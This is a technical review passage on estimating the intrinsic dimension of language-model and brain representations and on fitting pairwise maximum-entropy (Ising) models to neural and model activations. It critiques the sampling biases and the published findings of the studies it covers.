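These estimators can overestimate or underestimate the dimension. Noise pushes the estimate up by spreading points in every available direction. Chun and colleagues built a curved surface of known dimension, added moderate noise, and found that TwoNN greatly overestimated the dimension. In high dimensions the estimate is usually too low, because no realistic sample is dense enough to supply close neighbours. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that this shortfall grows drastically as the true dimension rises.

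### The bias from too few inputs

A participation ratio computed from a finite sample is usually too low. To see why, we can write it in terms of inputs instead of directions. For P centred activation vectors x, the ratio is

PR = (average of xᵢ·xᵢ)² / (average of (xᵢ·xⱼ)² over all pairs i, j)

Suppose a layer has 1,000 independent units with variance 1, and we record 500 inputs. The dot product of a vector with itself is about 1,000, so the numerator is about 1,000,000. The squared dot product of two different vectors averages 1,000. But one pair in 500 matches an input with itself, and these pairs, with squared dot products of about 1,000,000, add about 2,000 to the average. The denominator is therefore about 3,000, and a layer with 1,000 equal dimensions appears to have about 333. For Q dimensions and P inputs, the same argument gives PQ/(P + Q).

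Chun and colleagues derive a more general approximation:

1/naive ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true

Here "true" means the participation ratio for unlimited inputs and unlimited neurons. The Q term matters for brains because electrodes record only a small sample of the cells. In a network we can record every unit and want the value for that layer, so only the number of inputs biases the estimate. A layer whose ratio would be 200 with unlimited inputs will appear to have a ratio of 196 with 10,000 inputs, 143 with 500 and 67 with 100. Two categories of text with the same ratio could therefore appear to differ if they have different numbers of examples.

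Their correction leaves out the terms that cause bias by averaging only over pairs of different inputs. Where subtracting the mean brings in products of three or four inputs, all of those inputs must differ too. One version corrects for sampled inputs, another for sampled units, and a third for both. A small bias remains because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is itself biased.

They tested the estimator on simulated data with a known dimension of 50 and added noise, and it recovered nearly 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. With 200 inputs and 100 units, their formula predicts a naive ratio of about 29. Nobody knows the true dimension of brain data, so they checked whether the estimate stayed the same as they discarded inputs or neurons. In recordings from mouse visual cortex, two areas of monkey visual cortex and human brain scans, the version that corrects for both kinds of sampling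 was the most stable. They then ran 483 sentences in each of nine languages through a Llama 3 model and kept the last token's activations. Correcting for inputs alone worked as well as the full correction, and correcting for units alone did no better than the naive ratio, as expected when every unit is present. With a tenth of the sentences, the naive ratio was much too low in every layer but still rose and fell at roughly the right layers.

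Recovering a known answer is a stronger test than stability under subsampling, and the simulations provide this test too. The derivation assumes that inputs are drawn independently. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so excluding only the pairs that match a token with itself would not remove all of the bias. Sampling one token per document is safer.

### The rise in the middle layers

The best-known finding about language models is that the estimated intrinsic dimension rises in the middle layers and then falls. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension of LLM representations* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this using TwoNN on the last token of 100-word Wikipedia passages, with five separate samples of 10,000 passages. Every model had a peak in its middle layers, and OLMo, Pythia and Qwen models had another near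 the end. The estimates are small compared with the width of the layers. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of about 19 to 22 in six models whose layers are 768 to 2,048 units wide.

Researchers often interpret the peak as the stage at which a model builds abstract features of the text. Schulte and Rügamer object that the true intrinsic dimension cannot rise. Nearly every component of a network is a Lipschitz map, which means it stretches distances by at most some fixed factor, and such a map cannot increase dimension. It can fold or flatten a sheet but can't turn it into a solid. Yet they found that the measured dimension rises in image networks, within single image categories, and in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Intrinsic dimension is also a questionable concept for text, because there are only finitely many texts of a given length, and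 a finite set of points has dimension zero.

The theorem is correct and rules out describing the peak as a change in true dimension, but the peak can still be meaningful. For example, if 1,000 points are scattered over a ribbon of length 1 and width 0.0001, neighbouring points are about 0.001 apart, so the ribbon looks like a line and TwoNN gives an estimate near 1. If a layer stretches the width to 1, the estimate rises to 2, although the ribbon had two dimensions all along. A rising estimate can therefore mean that the network has amplified differences that were previously too small to affect which points are neighbours. That is a real change in the representation, and arguably a more interesting one than a change in the limiting dimension.

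The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of text. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compared passages ending in nouns with passages ending in prepositions. In Qwen3-8B, the nouns had a higher intrinsic dimension in nearly every layer, but the sample had over 2,600 different nouns and about 43 prepositions. With 25 words of each kind and 400 passages per word, the prepositions had the higher dimension, so the first result doesn't show that nouns have richer meanings.

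They explain the reversal by counting neighbours. Activations from passages that end in the same word cluster together. If a sample of N passages has n different final words, each word has N/n passages. When N/n is larger than the neighbourhood size k, all the neighbours can come from the same word, and the estimate describes how that word varies with context. When N/n is much smaller than k, the neighbours must come from other words, and the estimate describes the vocabulary. The switch begins at n = N/k, which is about 78 words for 10,000 passages and k = 128. As n increases, the estimate falls until the switch and rises after it. The formula has no fitted parameters and matched the data at all six neighbourhood sizes they tried.

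This makes the middle-layer peak harder to interpret but does not explain it away, since every layer receives the same passages. The share of neighbours with the same final word is close to 1 in the early and middle layers and falls to between 0.2 and 0.4 in the last layers for the most varied samples. Intrinsic dimension may therefore describe variation among passages ending in the same word in the early layers, and variation between passages ending in different words in the last layers.

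### Dimension and the prediction of brain responses

Activations from the middle layers also best predict human brain activity. In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024), three people listened to 20 hours of podcasts in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow. The researchers fitted a linear map from each layer's activations to the response at each point in the brain. In four models, the correlation across layers between intrinsic dimension and prediction accuracy ranged from 0.85 to 0.96.

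The larger follow-up, *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026), covers six language models and three speech models, and adds recordings from electrodes on the surface of nine patients' brains. The layer with the highest dimension was always within five layers of the layer that best predicted brain activity, and usually within one. Across all nine models, the correlation was 0.72 for the scans and 0.43 for the electrodes. Halving or doubling the neighbourhood size moved the peak in dimension by at most four layers.

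Any two smooth curves that rise and fall once over a few dozen layers will correlate strongly, so these coefficients are weaker evidence than they look. Measurements taken during training are more persuasive. In Pythia-6.9B, the peak in dimension moved during training and settled at layer 13, close to where the layers that best predict brain activity also ended up. A fixed effect of position in the network would not produce this shift.

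Cheng and colleagues also tested whether intrinsic dimension and brain prediction affect each other. When they fine-tuned a speech model to predict brain scans, its intrinsic dimension rose, as did the amount of word meaning that a linear readout could recover. But random features with a higher intrinsic dimension than any model layer predicted the brain badly, with a correlation of about 0.04, compared with more than 0.1 for the best layers. They conclude that high dimension is a symptom of rich features and does not itself improve prediction. In an appendix experiment, fine-tuning the same speech model to match the activations of Llama-3-8B improved its brain predictions and the recovery of word meaning, but did not raise its intrinsic dimension.

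Which layer best matches the brain may also depend on the brain area. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception in the Human Brain?* (2026) used the activations of text models reading image captions to predict responses in visual cortex. The predictions were most accurate after the high-dimensional layers rather than within them.

### Linear and nonlinear dimension in compositional text

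In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) asked whether dimension tracks the number of independent choices that go into a sentence. They generated 17-word sentences with 12 slots, such as job, colour and animal, and 50 possible words per slot. In one version they chose every word independently, giving 12 degrees of freedom. In others they tied neighbouring slots together in twos, threes or fours, leaving 6, 4 or 3. They also shuffled the words of each sentence to destroy its meaning. They estimated each layer's intrinsic dimension with TwoNN and measured its linear dimension as the number of directions needed to explain 99% of the variance.

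Both measures rose with the degrees of freedom. The linear dimension also grew in proportion to the width of the model and reached the thousands, while the intrinsic dimension stayed in the tens regardless of width. Shuffling raised the linear dimension and made the intrinsic dimension collapse. The linear dimension also tended to be higher for text that a file-compression program could shrink less, with rank correlations of 0.86 or more in seven of nine models. The intrinsic dimension showed almost no such relationship. Lee and colleagues infer that linear dimension reflects the form of the text and intrinsic dimension its meaning.

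Shuffled text differs from normal text in more than meaning. It is unlike anything in the training data, as the researchers acknowledge. Shuffling may also have changed the final words. An ordered sentence ends in one of 50 job titles, while a shuffled one can end in any of several hundred words. If the recorded token was that word and not a full stop, the shuffled text should have a lower intrinsic dimension even if meaning plays no role, according to the neighbour-counting argument of Osman and colleagues. This can't fully explain the collapse, because earlier work found the same collapse in natural passages, where shuffling should change the range of final words much less. Repeating the experiment with a fixed final word would show whether the final word contributes to the effect.

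Lee and colleagues also computed the participation ratio, which for ordered text was lower than the intrinsic dimension. They regarded this as a contradiction, since a surface with 20 intrinsic dimensions can't fit into fewer than 20 linear ones. They suggested the reason might be that the leading directions, up to the number given by the participation ratio, explained only 60–80% of the variance. They reported the values but declined to interpret them.

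The TwoNN estimate of a representation's intrinsic dimension can exceed its participation ratio without contradiction. Intrinsic dimension cannot exceed the number of directions that contain the whole surface, but the participation ratio weights directions by variance and can be far smaller than that number. If one of 20 independent coordinates has variance 100 and the others have variance 1, locating a point takes 20 numbers, but the participation ratio is 119²/10,019, or about 1.4. TwoNN depends on local distances, so one long direction affects it much less. Noise can widen the gap by raising the TwoNN estimate, and a small sample can widen it by lowering the participation ratio, although the second effect should be minor with 10,000 inputs.

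When the participation ratio is below the intrinsic dimension, a few directions therefore dominate the variance. Language models often have such directions because some of their coordinates take large values. These coordinates might also explain an odd result in the brain studies. In Pythia-6.9B, the participation ratio mostly rose with depth instead of peaking in the middle, and its correlation with brain prediction was −0.05, compared with 0.86 for the 99% count. Nobody seems to have checked whether removing the largest coordinates changes how the ratio varies with depth.

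### Dimensionality through training

Li and colleagues measured the effective rank and the exponent α throughout the training of Pythia and OLMo models, using the last token's activations in the final layer. The loss fell steadily, but the spectrum changed in three phases. First, while the learning rate was still ramping up, the activations collapsed onto a few directions. The effective rank then grew two- to threefold, and later shrank again as variance concentrated in the leading directions. The largest OLMo model they tracked showed signs of further expansion and contraction, so there may be more than three phases.

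During the expansion, the models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short phrases in the training data. Accuracy on trivia questions rose mostly during the later contraction. To find a cause, Li and colleagues trained a small linear model in which some output tokens were much more common than others and the layer had fewer dimensions than there were tokens. This model went through the same three phases, but the contraction disappeared when either condition was removed.

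Lee and colleagues also found that intrinsic dimension fell sharply early in training, before step 1,000 in three Pythia models. Around that step, the models began to improve at language tasks and shuffling began to lower the dimension. The shared timing suggests a general change in the network at that point, but neither study shows that the change in geometry produces the new abilities. Li and colleagues describe their evidence as mainly correlational.

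Training after pretraining changes the spectrum again. Li and colleagues measured a Llama-based 8-billion-parameter model through three stages of this training. Effective rank rose while the model learned to imitate example answers, and rose further while the model learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It then fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. After reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition maths problems than before when allowed 16 attempts at each, but fewer when allowed 256, which fits the idea that its answers had become less varied. This was one training sequence in one model, and a different recipe could well give different results.

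This is compatible with *GRRR* (2026), which finds that both imitation and reinforcement learning leave the singular values of the weight matrices almost unchanged. Activations also depend on how the weights line up with their inputs. Suppose a matrix scales one direction by 10 and the other by 1, and its inputs have variances of 100 and 1. If the stronger scaling falls on the larger variance, the outputs have variances of 10,000 and 1 and a participation ratio of about 1. If it falls on the smaller one, both outputs have a variance of 100 and the ratio is 2, though the matrix's singular values are the same. *GRRR* reports that post-training mainly moves energy between directions, which can change the activations without changing the singular values of the weights.

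The choice of input matters at least as much when tracking dimensionality during training as when comparing layers, because a single figure for the model can hide differences between inputs. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) describes a language model fine-tuned on time series. The model's effective rank on text fell from about 165 to 25 as it lost its ability to predict text, while its effective rank on time series fell only moderately.

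### What a dimension says about content

More dimensions do not always mean a better or richer representation, and a change in dimension can't be interpreted without knowing the task. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found many poorly performing models with a high effective rank, although it measured a weight matrix and not activations. In *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025), Ratzon and Barak trained small networks to predict where an agent would be after a move along a line of positions. Networks that saw only short moves solved the task with scattered, high-dimensional activations. Networks that saw moves up to half the length of the line learned the structure of the task, arranging their activations in the order of the positions, and the participation ratio dropped. In the Pythia models, by contrast, intrinsic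 dimension grew as language ability improved.

A direction's variance is also a poor guide to its importance. When Li and colleagues removed the ten highest-variance directions from Pythia-1B, its accuracy on four-choice science questions went from 83.8% to 84.9%. When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to 22.5%, no better than guessing. The model therefore did not need the directions that dominate the participation ratio for this task.

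No measure in this section can identify a feature, because swapping the activations for "cat" with those for "Tuesday" would leave every measure unchanged. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that dimension measures how complex the features are, not what they are. Dimension is useful for locating a change, such as a peak at layer 13, a collapse near step 1,000 or a contraction during reinforcement learning. A researcher who finds that reinforcement learning has lowered the effective rank can then compare the covariance matrices from before and after training, find the directions that lost variance, and check which sparse-autoencoder latents point along them. If those latents have readable descriptions, the researcher can use them to identify the features involved.

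## Fitting a pairwise maximum-entropy model

A pairwise maximum-entropy model describes which units in a layer depend on which, information that a covariance spectrum doesn't provide. The model treats each unit as either on or off. It matches each unit's average activity and each pair's correlation in the data, and assumes as little else as possible. Comparing the model with the data shows how much of a group's joint activity these averages and pairwise correlations explain.

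The best-known application is to the retina. In 2006, Schneidman, Berry and colleagues recorded 40 cells in a salamander's retina during nature films and noted whether each cell spiked in each 20-millisecond window (*Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*). Nine in ten pairwise correlations were weak, between −0.02 and 0.1, but the cells as a group were far from independent. Ten cells spiked together several times a minute, while independent cells would do so once every three weeks. Either the many weak pairwise correlations add up to produce this joint spiking, or larger groups of cells interact in ways that can't be seen in pairs.

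### From averages to probabilities

Let sᵢ be +1 when unit i is on and −1 when it is off. Ten units have 1,024 possible patterns, so a distribution over them has 1,023 free probabilities. Single units and pairs give only 55 numbers, the 10 averages of sᵢ and the 45 averages of sᵢsⱼ. Infinitely many distributions fit these averages. The maximum-entropy distribution is the most uncertain of them, and any other would contain structure that the averages don't require.

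To find it, we give each constraint a Lagrange multiplier: hᵢ for each unit's average, Jᵢⱼ for each pair's, and λ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to the probability of every pattern s is zero:

−ln P(s) − 1 + λ + Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ = 0

The last sum counts each pair once. Solving for P(s) gives

P(s) = (1/Z) exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

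where Z is the sum of the exponential over all 2ᴺ patterns of N units. Physicists know this formula as the Ising model of a magnet, in which each sᵢ is the orientation of a tiny magnet, hᵢ is the field acting on it, and Jᵢⱼ is the coupling between two of them. A positive hᵢ favours the on state and a positive Jᵢⱼ favours two units being in the same state. If every coupling is zero, the units are independent. Some papers write 0 instead of −1 for the off state, which makes every coupling four times as large, so couplings from different papers are comparable only after a check of this convention.

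### Why a coupling differs from a correlation

Suppose units A and B are each coupled to C with strength 1 but not to each other, and all fields are zero. A and B then each have a correlation of tanh(1) = 0.76 with C, and a correlation of 0.76² = 0.58 with each other. Someone looking only at the correlations might infer three couplings, but the model has only two.

Schneidman and colleagues found such cases in the retina. One pair of cells had a coupling of only −0.02 but a correlation of 0.11, high for this recording, because both were strongly coupled to a third cell. Another pair had a coupling of 0.13 but almost no correlation, because an indirect route through a third cell, with one positive and one negative coupling, cancelled the effect of the direct coupling. About 40% of all triangles of cells contained conflicting couplings of this kind.

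Nguyen, Zecchina and Berg (2017), in *Inverse statistical problems*, warn against treating the couplings between neurons as a wiring diagram. Couplings are symmetric, whereas synapses generally aren't, and two recorded cells can appear coupled because an unrecorded cell drives both. In the example above, leaving C out of the data would raise the fitted coupling between A and B from 0 to 0.66.

In artificial networks, interpreting couplings as wiring is often wrong. Neurons in the same MLP layer have no weights between them. They all compute their activations from the same residual stream vector, so any coupling between two of them comes from that shared input and the mix of texts. A "direct" dependence in the pairwise model means only that the other units in the matrix don't account for it.

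### Four ways to fit the model

The simplest fitting procedure starts from a guess, computes the model's averages, and compares them with the data. If two units are in the same state more often in the data than in the model, it raises their coupling, and if less often, it lowers it. The likelihood has a single peak, so small steps of this kind lead to the best fit. Computing the model's averages is the slow part, because it requires a sum over all 2ᴺ patterns, which is 32,768 patterns for 15 units and about 10¹² for 40. *Are biological systems poised at criticality? (2010)* describes fits by direct summation for groups of up to 15 cells.

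For all 40 cells, researchers used Monte Carlo simulation instead. The computer starts with any pattern and repeatedly updates one unit at a time, using the probabilities the model implies, then averages over the patterns it visits. Researchers have to run a new simulation each time they adjust the couplings. The averages are also noisy, and they can be badly wrong if the model has two very different groups of likely patterns and the simulation rarely crosses between them.

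Pseudolikelihood avoids Z altogether. If we hold all units but one fixed, Z cancels and the formula becomes

P(sᵢ = +1 | the others) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2hᵢ − 2Σⱼ Jᵢⱼsⱼ))

This is a logistic regression of one unit on the rest. Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, notes that it is also exactly an artificial neuron with a logistic activation function. A researcher runs one regression per unit, halves the coefficients, and averages the two estimates of each coupling. An ordinary computer can do this for hundreds of units. However, this method doesn't give the model's entropy, which the usual test of success requires.

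All three methods estimate a coupling for every pair of units, and the number of pairs grows quickly. A layer of 4,096 units has 8.4 million pairs. Neuroscientists run out of recording time long before they have enough data for that many couplings. Di Carlo, Mignacco and colleagues (2025) note in *Neural subspaces, minimax entropy, and mean-field theory for networks of neurons* that the correlation matrix doesn't have full rank when there are fewer samples than neurons. Researchers who study language models can always run more text, so computation limits them more than data does.

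In the fourth method, from *Exact minimax entropy models of large-scale neuronal activity*, Lynn, Yu and colleagues (2024) keep only the small set of pairwise correlations that reduces uncertainty the most. Each candidate set has a maximum-entropy model, and the best set is the one whose model has the lowest entropy, hence "minimax entropy". Finding the best set is infeasible in general but easy if the chosen pairs must form a tree, a network without loops. The reduction in entropy is then the sum of the mutual informations of the chosen pairs. A computer can find the best tree by starting from any unit and repeatedly attaching the new unit that has the highest mutual information with a unit already in the tree. The time this takes grows with the square of the number of units.

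The couplings also follow from a formula. If pᵢ and pⱼ are the fractions of rows on which two linked units are on and pᵢⱼ is the fraction on which both are on, the coupling (with 0 for off) is

J = ln [ pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢ − pⱼ + pᵢⱼ) / ((pᵢ − pᵢⱼ)(pⱼ − pᵢⱼ)) ]

Two units that are each on for 10% of rows, and on together for 5%, have a coupling of ln 17, or about 2.8.

Lynn and colleagues applied this to 1,485 neurons in a mouse's hippocampus. The best tree used about 0.1% of the pairwise correlations and reduced uncertainty about the population's state by 14.4%, or 26.2 bits, more than 50 times the reduction from a random tree. It also predicted how often large numbers of cells were active together, and it became more accurate as the population grew. Much of the remaining 86% of the uncertainty may be variability that no model of these cells could remove.

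Nearly all the couplings in the tree were positive, although most pairs of cells were negatively correlated. Lynn and colleagues suggest that a sparse backbone of excitatory interactions may drive the collective activity. However, the method ranks pairs by mutual information, which favours positive links between rarely active cells even if mutual exclusion is common. If two cells are each active 1% of the time, their mutual information is 0.08 bits when they are always active together, but only 0.00015 bits when they are never active together. SAE latents are also rarely active, so a tree fitted to them would have the same bias.

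### Scoring the model

The standard test of success compares three entropies. S₁ is the entropy of the model that treats units as independent, S₂ is that of the pairwise model, and S_N is that of the data. The difference S₁ − S_N, called the multi-information, measures all the dependence in the group, whatever its form. The score is the share of it that pairs account for:

score = (S₁ − S₂) / (S₁ − S_N)

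Suppose three identical units are each on in half of the rows. Independent units with the same averages would have 3 bits of entropy, but these have 1 bit because they are all on or all off in every row. The pairwise averages require every pair to match in every row, so the model allows only the same two patterns. S₂ is therefore also 1 bit, and the score is (3 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 1. The fitted couplings are infinite in this case, so software will return large numbers that depend on its penalty term or stopping rule.

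Now suppose two units are independent coin flips and the third is their exclusive or (XOR), which is on when exactly one of them is on. The first two units determine the third, so the real entropy is 2 bits. But each pair of units is independent, so all couplings are zero and S₂ is 3 bits. The score is (3 − 3)/(3 − 2) = 0. XOR is also the textbook example of synergy, which is information available only from several units together.

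The score of 0 depends on the inputs being on half the time. The table shows the scores for the same rule when the inputs are on less often.

| Case | S₁ | S₂ | S₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three identical units, on for 50% of rows | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR, inputs on for 50% | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| XOR, inputs on for 10% | 1.62 | 1.11 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| XOR, inputs on for 1% | 0.302 | 0.165 | 0.162 | 0.98 |

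When the inputs are rarely active, an active input is nearly always the only active one. The third unit is therefore on in almost every row where either input is on, and a pairwise model can capture this. The model then predicts that the third unit is also on when both inputs are on, but XOR turns it off. Only these rows distinguish XOR from OR, and they are so rare that getting them all wrong barely worsens the model's fit.

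Schneidman and colleagues computed the score for 250 groups of ten retinal cells, and it averaged about 90%. For one group, the independent model predicted that a certain pattern would occur once in three years, but it occurred once a minute. The pairwise model predicted the rates of common patterns to within 10%. Distinguishing the pairwise model from the data would typically take thousands of independent samples, about a hundred times as many as for the independent model.

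They also tried a model in which cells respond to the film independently of one another, so that all correlation comes from the shared stimulus. It explained less of the dependence than the pairwise model in 232 of the 250 groups, despite having about 10,000 parameters instead of 55. The pairwise model scored similarly with other films, other window sizes, guinea pig retinas and cultured cortical neurons. *Are biological systems poised at criticality?* cites higher figures, 98 to 99%, for groups of three to seven parasol cells, a type of retinal cell.

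The groups had to be small because S_N requires the frequency of every pattern. *A tractable method for describing complex couplings between neurons and population rate (2016)* puts the limit at about 20 neurons. A small sample also distorts the score, because an entropy computed from observed frequencies is usually too low. Ten independent units, each on half the time, would appear to have about 0.4 bits of multi-information in 2,000 rows. Almost none of it would be pairwise, so a researcher could easily mistake it for interactions among three or more units. The error falls below 0.01 bits with 100,000 independent rows.

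For larger groups, researchers test the model against statistics they didn't fit, such as how often three particular cells are active together. Meshulam and Bialek stress that these predictions have no free parameters, because the means and pairwise correlations already determine every coupling. In a related test on the hippocampus recording, Lynn's models of single neurons, each fitted to a selected set of the others, predicted 99.85% of triplet correlations to within experimental error. That is impressive, but the error bars are wide for rare events such as three quiet cells firing at once.

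### Why small groups nearly always fit

The retina result suggested that pairwise models might describe whole brain areas. Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2008), in *Pairwise maximum entropy models for studying large biological systems*, showed that a high score in a small group provides almost no evidence for this. If N units are each active on a fraction p of rows, and Np is much smaller than 1, then

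1 − score ≈ c (N − 2) p

where c depends on the pairwise and triplet correlations but not on N or p. The score is therefore close to 1 for any distribution at all, as long as the group is small enough and quiet enough.

This follows from counting active units. When Np is small, most rows have no active unit, some have one, a few have two, and even fewer have three. A pairwise model matches how often each unit is active and how often each pair is active together, so it can err only on the rare rows with three or more. The total dependence grows as N²p² and the part the model misses grows as N³p³, so the fraction missed is proportional to Np.

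The pairwise model's behaviour can change at about N = 1/p, which is 10 units at 10% activity and 1,000 units at 0.1%. Only results from groups well above this size can be extrapolated to larger ones. The retinal cells fired between 0.3 and 4.5 times a second, so each was active in 0.6% to 9% of the 20-millisecond windows. The crossover therefore lies between 11 and 167 cells, above the ten in each group. Roudi and colleagues concluded that most neural datasets studied by then were below the crossover. They showed that the early successes couldn't establish whether pairwise models work in large populations, but they didn't show that the models fail there.

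Shorter time windows make the problem worse. They lower p and so improve the score, but they also make neighbouring windows more dependent on each other, which the pairwise model doesn't account for. For a language model, the equivalent choice is the threshold above which a unit counts as on. Raising the threshold makes activity rarer and the score higher, even if the network's computation involves many three-way interactions. A paper that reports the score should therefore also report Np.

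The trap affects some units in a language model much more than others. If attention heads are thresholded at their median, p is 50% and the crossover is at two units, so a score from ten or fifteen heads would be informative. If about 64 of 32,768 SAE latents are active on each token, p averages 0.2% and the crossover is at about 500 latents. The score can be computed exactly for only about 20 latents, so a high score is guaranteed for typical latents.

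### Fits to the activations of language models

At least two studies from 2026 fit pairwise models to the activations of trained language models. Both use the couplings to find groups of related units, and neither reports the score.

In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) studied the attention heads of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. Xu defined a head's activation as the largest attention weight it gave to any position, and counted the head as on when this exceeded the head's median. Xu fitted the couplings to 2,000 inputs by pseudolikelihood and grouped strongly coupled heads into clusters. In each of five tests, Xu switched off one cluster and compared the damage with that from switching off five random sets of heads, each the same size as the cluster.

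In Pythia and OLMo, removing the cluster did more damage in all four tests, on both artificial repeated sequences and natural text. In OLMo, switching off five heads in the first layer did as much damage on the repeated sequences as switching off all 16 heads in that layer. On natural text, removing a ten-head cluster cut the model's accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4%. In OLMoE, the clusters on natural text matched known types of heads only after Xu separated the inputs by which experts they used, and removing the 22 heads in the best cluster improved the model's predictions instead of worsening them.

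The successes are weaker evidence for the couplings than they look. Xu used existing labels of head types to choose the number of clusters and the cluster to test. In the tests on repeated sequences, the random heads came from the same layers as the cluster, and the damage exceeded the controls' average by only about two standard deviations. The effects on natural text were far larger on some measures, but the random heads in those tests came from the whole network, while the clusters lay in the first few layers. If early heads matter more in general, part of the difference is due to the clusters' position rather than the couplings.

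Xu also compared the couplings with mutual information between pairs of heads. In the two dense models, clusters based on mutual information matched the known head types about twice as well as clusters based on couplings. Xu suggests that the median threshold removes differences in how often heads are active, which leaves the couplings little to correct. Noise is another possible reason, since each regression for OLMo estimated 255 coefficients from 2,000 inputs. The pairwise model's main advantage over counting is that it accounts for the rest of the population, but that didn't help here.

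*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to SAE latents to find sets that jointly represent a continuous quantity, such as temperature, along a curve or surface. The sign of the couplings indicates how a set does this. Couplings are positive when a few latents span the whole surface and are active together, negative when each latent covers its own patch and they exclude one another, and mixed when the patches overlap.

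In artificial data built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, the couplings recovered which latents belonged to which shape. In an SAE trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias without using labels. It also found a group that nobody had looked for, which tracks the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Someone reading that group's latents one at a time would probably have missed that they belonged together, so this is the clearest case so far of a pairwise model adding to a feature-level analysis.

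The Ising model may not have been necessary. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of measuring the relation between latents, using the top three latents for each of three concepts. The Ising couplings separated the concepts well, but so did conditional co-activation, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, which only requires counting. The similarity of the latents' directions and the correlation of their activations did worse. Nine latents are too few to show which measure is best across all 32,768. Bhalla and colleagues also call the grouping a workaround that is only as reliable as the latents it starts from.

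Estimating negative couplings between latents also takes a lot of text. Two independent latents that are each active on 0.2% of tokens should both be active on four tokens in a million. A researcher therefore needs several million tokens before the lack of any overlap is much evidence of a negative coupling, and more if the tokens come from a few documents.

Testing directly whether pairs suffice in a language model would take little compute. A researcher could take groups of ten attention heads, threshold each head at its median, record 100,000 rows from separate documents, and fit the pairwise model by summing over all 1,024 patterns. A score near 1 would show that three-way interactions hardly matter in these groups, and a low score would identify heads worth examining together.

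### Heat capacity and claims of criticality

Because the pairwise model has the form of a physical system, researchers can ask whether that system is near a phase transition, a point at which collective behaviour changes abruptly. The critical brain hypothesis holds that brains operate near such a point, where a small disturbance can spread through the whole system. To test this with a fitted model, researchers define the energy of a pattern as E = −Σ hᵢsᵢ − Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ, add an artificial temperature T so that P is proportional to exp(−E/T), and compute the heat capacity:

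C(T) = (⟨E²⟩ − ⟨E⟩²) / T²

The fitted model has T = 1. In a magnet, a peak in heat capacity that becomes sharper as the magnet grows marks a phase transition. If the peak for a group of neurons lies near T = 1, it may suggest that the brain is tuned to a critical point, but it does not prove it.

A peak in the heat capacity is not enough to show criticality, because independent units also have one. The heat capacity of a single unit with field h is (h/T)²/cosh²(h/T), which is largest when |h/T| is about 1.2. A unit that is on for 8% of rows has a field of about −1.2, so its heat capacity peaks close to T = 1. A thousand such units with no interactions would have a peak at the same temperature. To argue for criticality, one therefore has to show that the heat capacity per unit grows with the size of the group.

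Shared input can also produce that growth. At T = 1, heat capacity is the variance of the patterns' log-probability. Suppose half of the rows come from prose, where each unit is independently on 5% of the time, and half from code, where each is on 20% of the time. The average log-probability then differs between prose and code by an amount proportional to N, so the variance of the log-probability grows as N². The heat capacity per unit is about 2.6 for 100 units and 23 for 1,000, and it grows without limit as units are added, even though the units don't interact and nothing is tuned to a critical point. Language model activations also come from a mixture of text types, so repeating the analysis within a single type of text is a useful control.

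The choice of constraints can also push a fitted model towards a phase transition. Di Carlo and colleagues fitted a simpler maximum-entropy model that matches only the mean and variance of the total activity. For neurons in the retina, hippocampus and other areas, the variance was too large for the standard approximate solution. The exact solution lay close to a transition at which the population would switch between a quiet state and a very active one, but real recordings show no such switching. Models that matched the variance along several directions failed in similar ways, while a model that matched the full distribution of activity along those directions described the hippocampus well. The transition was therefore a property of an inadequate model. Full pairwise models may not behave the same way, but the result shows that matching chosen averages can place a model near a transition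 even when the brain is not near one. Lynn and colleagues report signatures of criticality in their tree model of the hippocampus, and these may also come from the choice of constraints.

*Ising models of deep neural networks* (Stosic, Stosic and Stosic, 2022) applies the Ising model to a transformer's weights instead of its activations. It takes the weights as the couplings, treats the neurons as units that can be +1 or −1, and estimates how many of all possible patterns have each energy. In the trained language model BERT-base, the range of energies was 2.74 per unit, compared with 0.90 with shuffled weights. The heat capacity also peaked at a temperature about three times higher in the trained OPT-125M model than in its shuffled version.

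These results describe how the weights are arranged, since the calculation uses no text and most of the patterns would never occur in the running network. The mapping also leaves out residual connections, which carry much of a transformer's signal. The shuffling moved weights between layers, so it removed differences in scale between layers as well as any finer structure. Shuffling within each layer would separate the two. Stosic and colleagues suggest that the energy range could measure a network's quality without test data. But after they shuffled 20% of the weights in GPT-2, the range was the same as in a fully shuffled network, while the perplexity (a measure of prediction error) had risen by only about 30%. The range had lost almost all its information about quality while the network still worked fairly well.

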